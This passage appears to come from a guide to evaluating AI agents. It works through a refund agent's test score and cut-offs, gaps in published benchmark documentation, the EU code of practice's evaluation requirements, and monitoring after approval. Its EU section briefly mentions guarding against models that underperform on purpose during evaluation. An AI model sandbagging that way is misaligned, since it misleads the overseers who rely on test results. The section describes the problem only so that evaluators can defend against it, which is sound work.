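Suppose the company uses the cut-off of 191 correct answers that follows from its costs. The agent passes with 192, but sampling error leaves that decision in doubt. Each of the last three changes also turns the gain into a loss, so the approval depends on all three assumptions.

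The agent fails at the original cut-off of 194, and none of these changes would make it pass. The decision to keep review could be wrong only if the test understated the agent's accuracy, for example because an answer key was wrong or the grader rejected good work. Correcting two such mistakes among the eight failures would raise the score to 194.

Under either rule, the designer should spend the next hour checking whether each of the eight failures was really wrong and what it would have cost, because the cost of failures changes the result by more than $9 a request. After that, the designer could confirm the live mix by counting the disputed requests in 100 random messages from the log. If 35 are disputed, the 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 45 percent, and the agent stops paying for itself at about 26 percent. Regrading accepted settlements comes next. Writing 430 more items,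 to reach the 630 that the company once calculated it needed, would take weeks and wouldn't correct the mix, the grader or the costs.

It is tempting to add the corrections together. The live mix lowers the score by 2.5 points and the grader's mistakes lower it by 2.1, which seems to leave 91.4 percent. But the grader also judged the disputed requests, so the company has to reweight the accepted settlements first and then apply the grader correction:

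$$\frac{0.935 + 0.50 - 1}{0.99 + 0.50 - 1} \approx 0.887$$

The answer is about 89 percent. The correction divides by 0.49, which roughly doubles the effect of the change in mix. This figure assumes that the grader spots mistakes equally well in simple and disputed requests. If it is worse at spotting them in disputed ones, the true figure may be lower still. The calculation can't simply include the $8.44 loss either, because the cost of the mistakes the grader missed is unknown.

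Chen found a similar problem in an experiment on translating an agent's working documents. The agent broke down in fewer conversations when only the policy, only the tool descriptions or only the error messages were translated, but the reduction from translating all three didn't equal the sum of the separate reductions. Some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When two assumptions are doubtful, the safest approach is to change them together and recalculate from the individual trials.

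### An argument that others can attack

The company can write up its result in the order Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend: the claim, its conditions, the evidence for and against them, and the narrowed claim.

The refund company might first claim that the agent can settle all requests alone for the next year and save money. One condition is that no more than about 26 percent of requests are disputed. Because this condition includes a number, a colleague could refute the claim by counting disputed requests, which a vaguer condition such as "the test items are representative" would not allow. The evidence for the claim is 192 correct settlements out of 200. The evidence against it, including the mix of live requests, the lenient grader and the two expensive furniture refunds, should appear just as prominently in the same document.

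The claim could be narrowed to let the agent settle simple requests for up to $100, while an employee approves everything else. The agent got 159 of 160 simple requests right, and the 95 percent interval for its accuracy runs from 96.5 to 99.9 percent. If the grader missed one mistake in addition to the one it caught, the interval would still start at about 95.6 percent, just above the required level. The test provides little evidence about the risk of expensive mistakes, so the $100 limit addresses that risk.

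The narrower claim holds only if something recognizes disputed requests before the agent settles them. If the agent does this sorting itself, the company has to test that too. A good way to find such gaps is to give the draft to someone who would prefer the opposite decision, such as the manager of the employees who now review refunds.

### What public reports leave out

Readers can challenge an argument only if they can see what it is based on. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked their documentation. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. The limit on output length was missing for 95.6 percent, and temperature, which controls how much the output varies, for 93.9 percent. For agent benchmarks,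 the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent were always missing. A company comparing two agents from such reports can't tell whether one was allowed ten times as many steps as the other.

The benchmarks themselves were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of the information that Reuel and colleagues looked for, and none linked to a plan registered in advance or noted whether it was still in use. Some of this information may exist in places their software didn't search, and notes on current use appear only if someone volunteers them. Their figures describe public documentation, which can be poor even when the evaluation was careful.

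For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results, so readers usually had nothing to compare a score with. Of the 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, 94 had results that differed by more than a 5 percent threshold. Chance could explain some of these differences, since the threshold ignores sampling error. Still, when a buyer finds only one score, another evaluator might well have reported a noticeably different one.

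### What the EU code requires

The European Union asks much more of developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its code of practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs can follow it to show compliance with the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, with xAI signing only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission will start enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

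Appendix 3 of that chapter sets the requirements for model evaluations. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they come under three headings:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. Developers can show it with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of the records and blinding of human graders.
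- External validity means that the results are a fair guide to behavior outside the test. Developers can document how the test environment differs from the real world.
- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The appendix also requires developers to help the model at least as well as a relevant attacker could, guard against models that underperform on purpose, and test whether safeguards withstand attack. Evaluators must have enough time, with 20 business days given as a suitable minimum for most cases, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already judged safe, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

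Elsewhere, the chapter requires developers to explain why they consider the risks acceptable and to list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate that explanation. Like the refund company's argument, this explanation is one that others can challenge. Developers must also give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is very few, because if one record in ten is faulty, a random sample of five has a 59 percent chance of containing no faulty records. The AI Office can ask for more, and it should whenever a decision depends heavily on one evaluation.

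The refund company doesn't develop such a model, so none of this binds it, but it could use the three headings as a checklist for its own supplier.

### Comparing the prediction with what happened

Once the agent is approved, the company can compare its test score with live results. On simple requests, the agent made one mistake on 160 test items, an error rate of about 0.6 percent. Suppose an employee then checks 100 random settlements a month for six months and finds 24 mistakes in 600, or 4 percent. The agent is still worth using, because the limit is 5 percent. But an agent with a 4 percent error rate would have only about a 1 percent chance of making at most one mistake on 160 items. Either the test is easier than the work or something has changed since the test, and the company should find out which before relying on the test to evaluate another agent.

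The company should decide in advance what would make it retire or rebuild the test. It might do so if live errors are well above what the score implied, if the refund policy changes, or if engineers have used the reserved items to adjust the agent. The EU safety chapter has similar triggers for updating a developer's report, including a change in the model's abilities or use, a serious incident or near miss, and new evidence that the original evaluations poorly predicted real behavior.

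A test that has become too easy can still be used to check whether an agent has got worse. Anthropic moves tasks that its agents have mastered into a set it runs continuously for this purpose. The refund company's items about cracked kettles may no longer distinguish between two good agents, but a sudden drop in scores on them would still be a warning.

### The systems that were turned away

Follow-up can reveal false passes but not false fails, because the company sees live results only from agents it approved. Someone will notice if an approved agent makes too many mistakes, but no one will see that a rejected agent would have done well. The company therefore sees only reasons to raise the cut-off, so the rule may become stricter over the years without becoming better.

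The same gap can make a good test look useless. Suppose every approved agent scored between 97 and 99 percent. Their live error rates may barely correlate with these small score differences, even if agents that scored 80 percent would have made many more errors.

Partial trials can supply some of the missing results. A refused agent can draft settlements for an employee to approve, which adds little work because the employee is already reviewing those requests. But drafts don't show how customers would respond to the agent, including whether they would learn to exploit it. To find out, the company could let the agent settle 200 randomly chosen small claims alone. Even if it got 10 percent of them wrong, the expected loss by the company's formula would be $800. Employees would settle a similar random group for comparison, and whoever judged the results wouldn't know who had settled which claims.

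Such a trial needs its own limits. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds in advance for reviewing, pausing or stopping a trial. For example, the refund company might stop its trial after ten mistakes.

Developers of advanced models can do something similar by giving access to a few vetted users first and expanding it as they monitor the results. The EU chapter lists this approach among its examples of safety measures. It can show how useful a model is, but vetted users are unlikely to try to misuse it. If a developer holds back a model because it might help someone attack a power grid, a live trial with likely attackers could lead to such an attack, so the developer may never learn whether the decision was a false fail.
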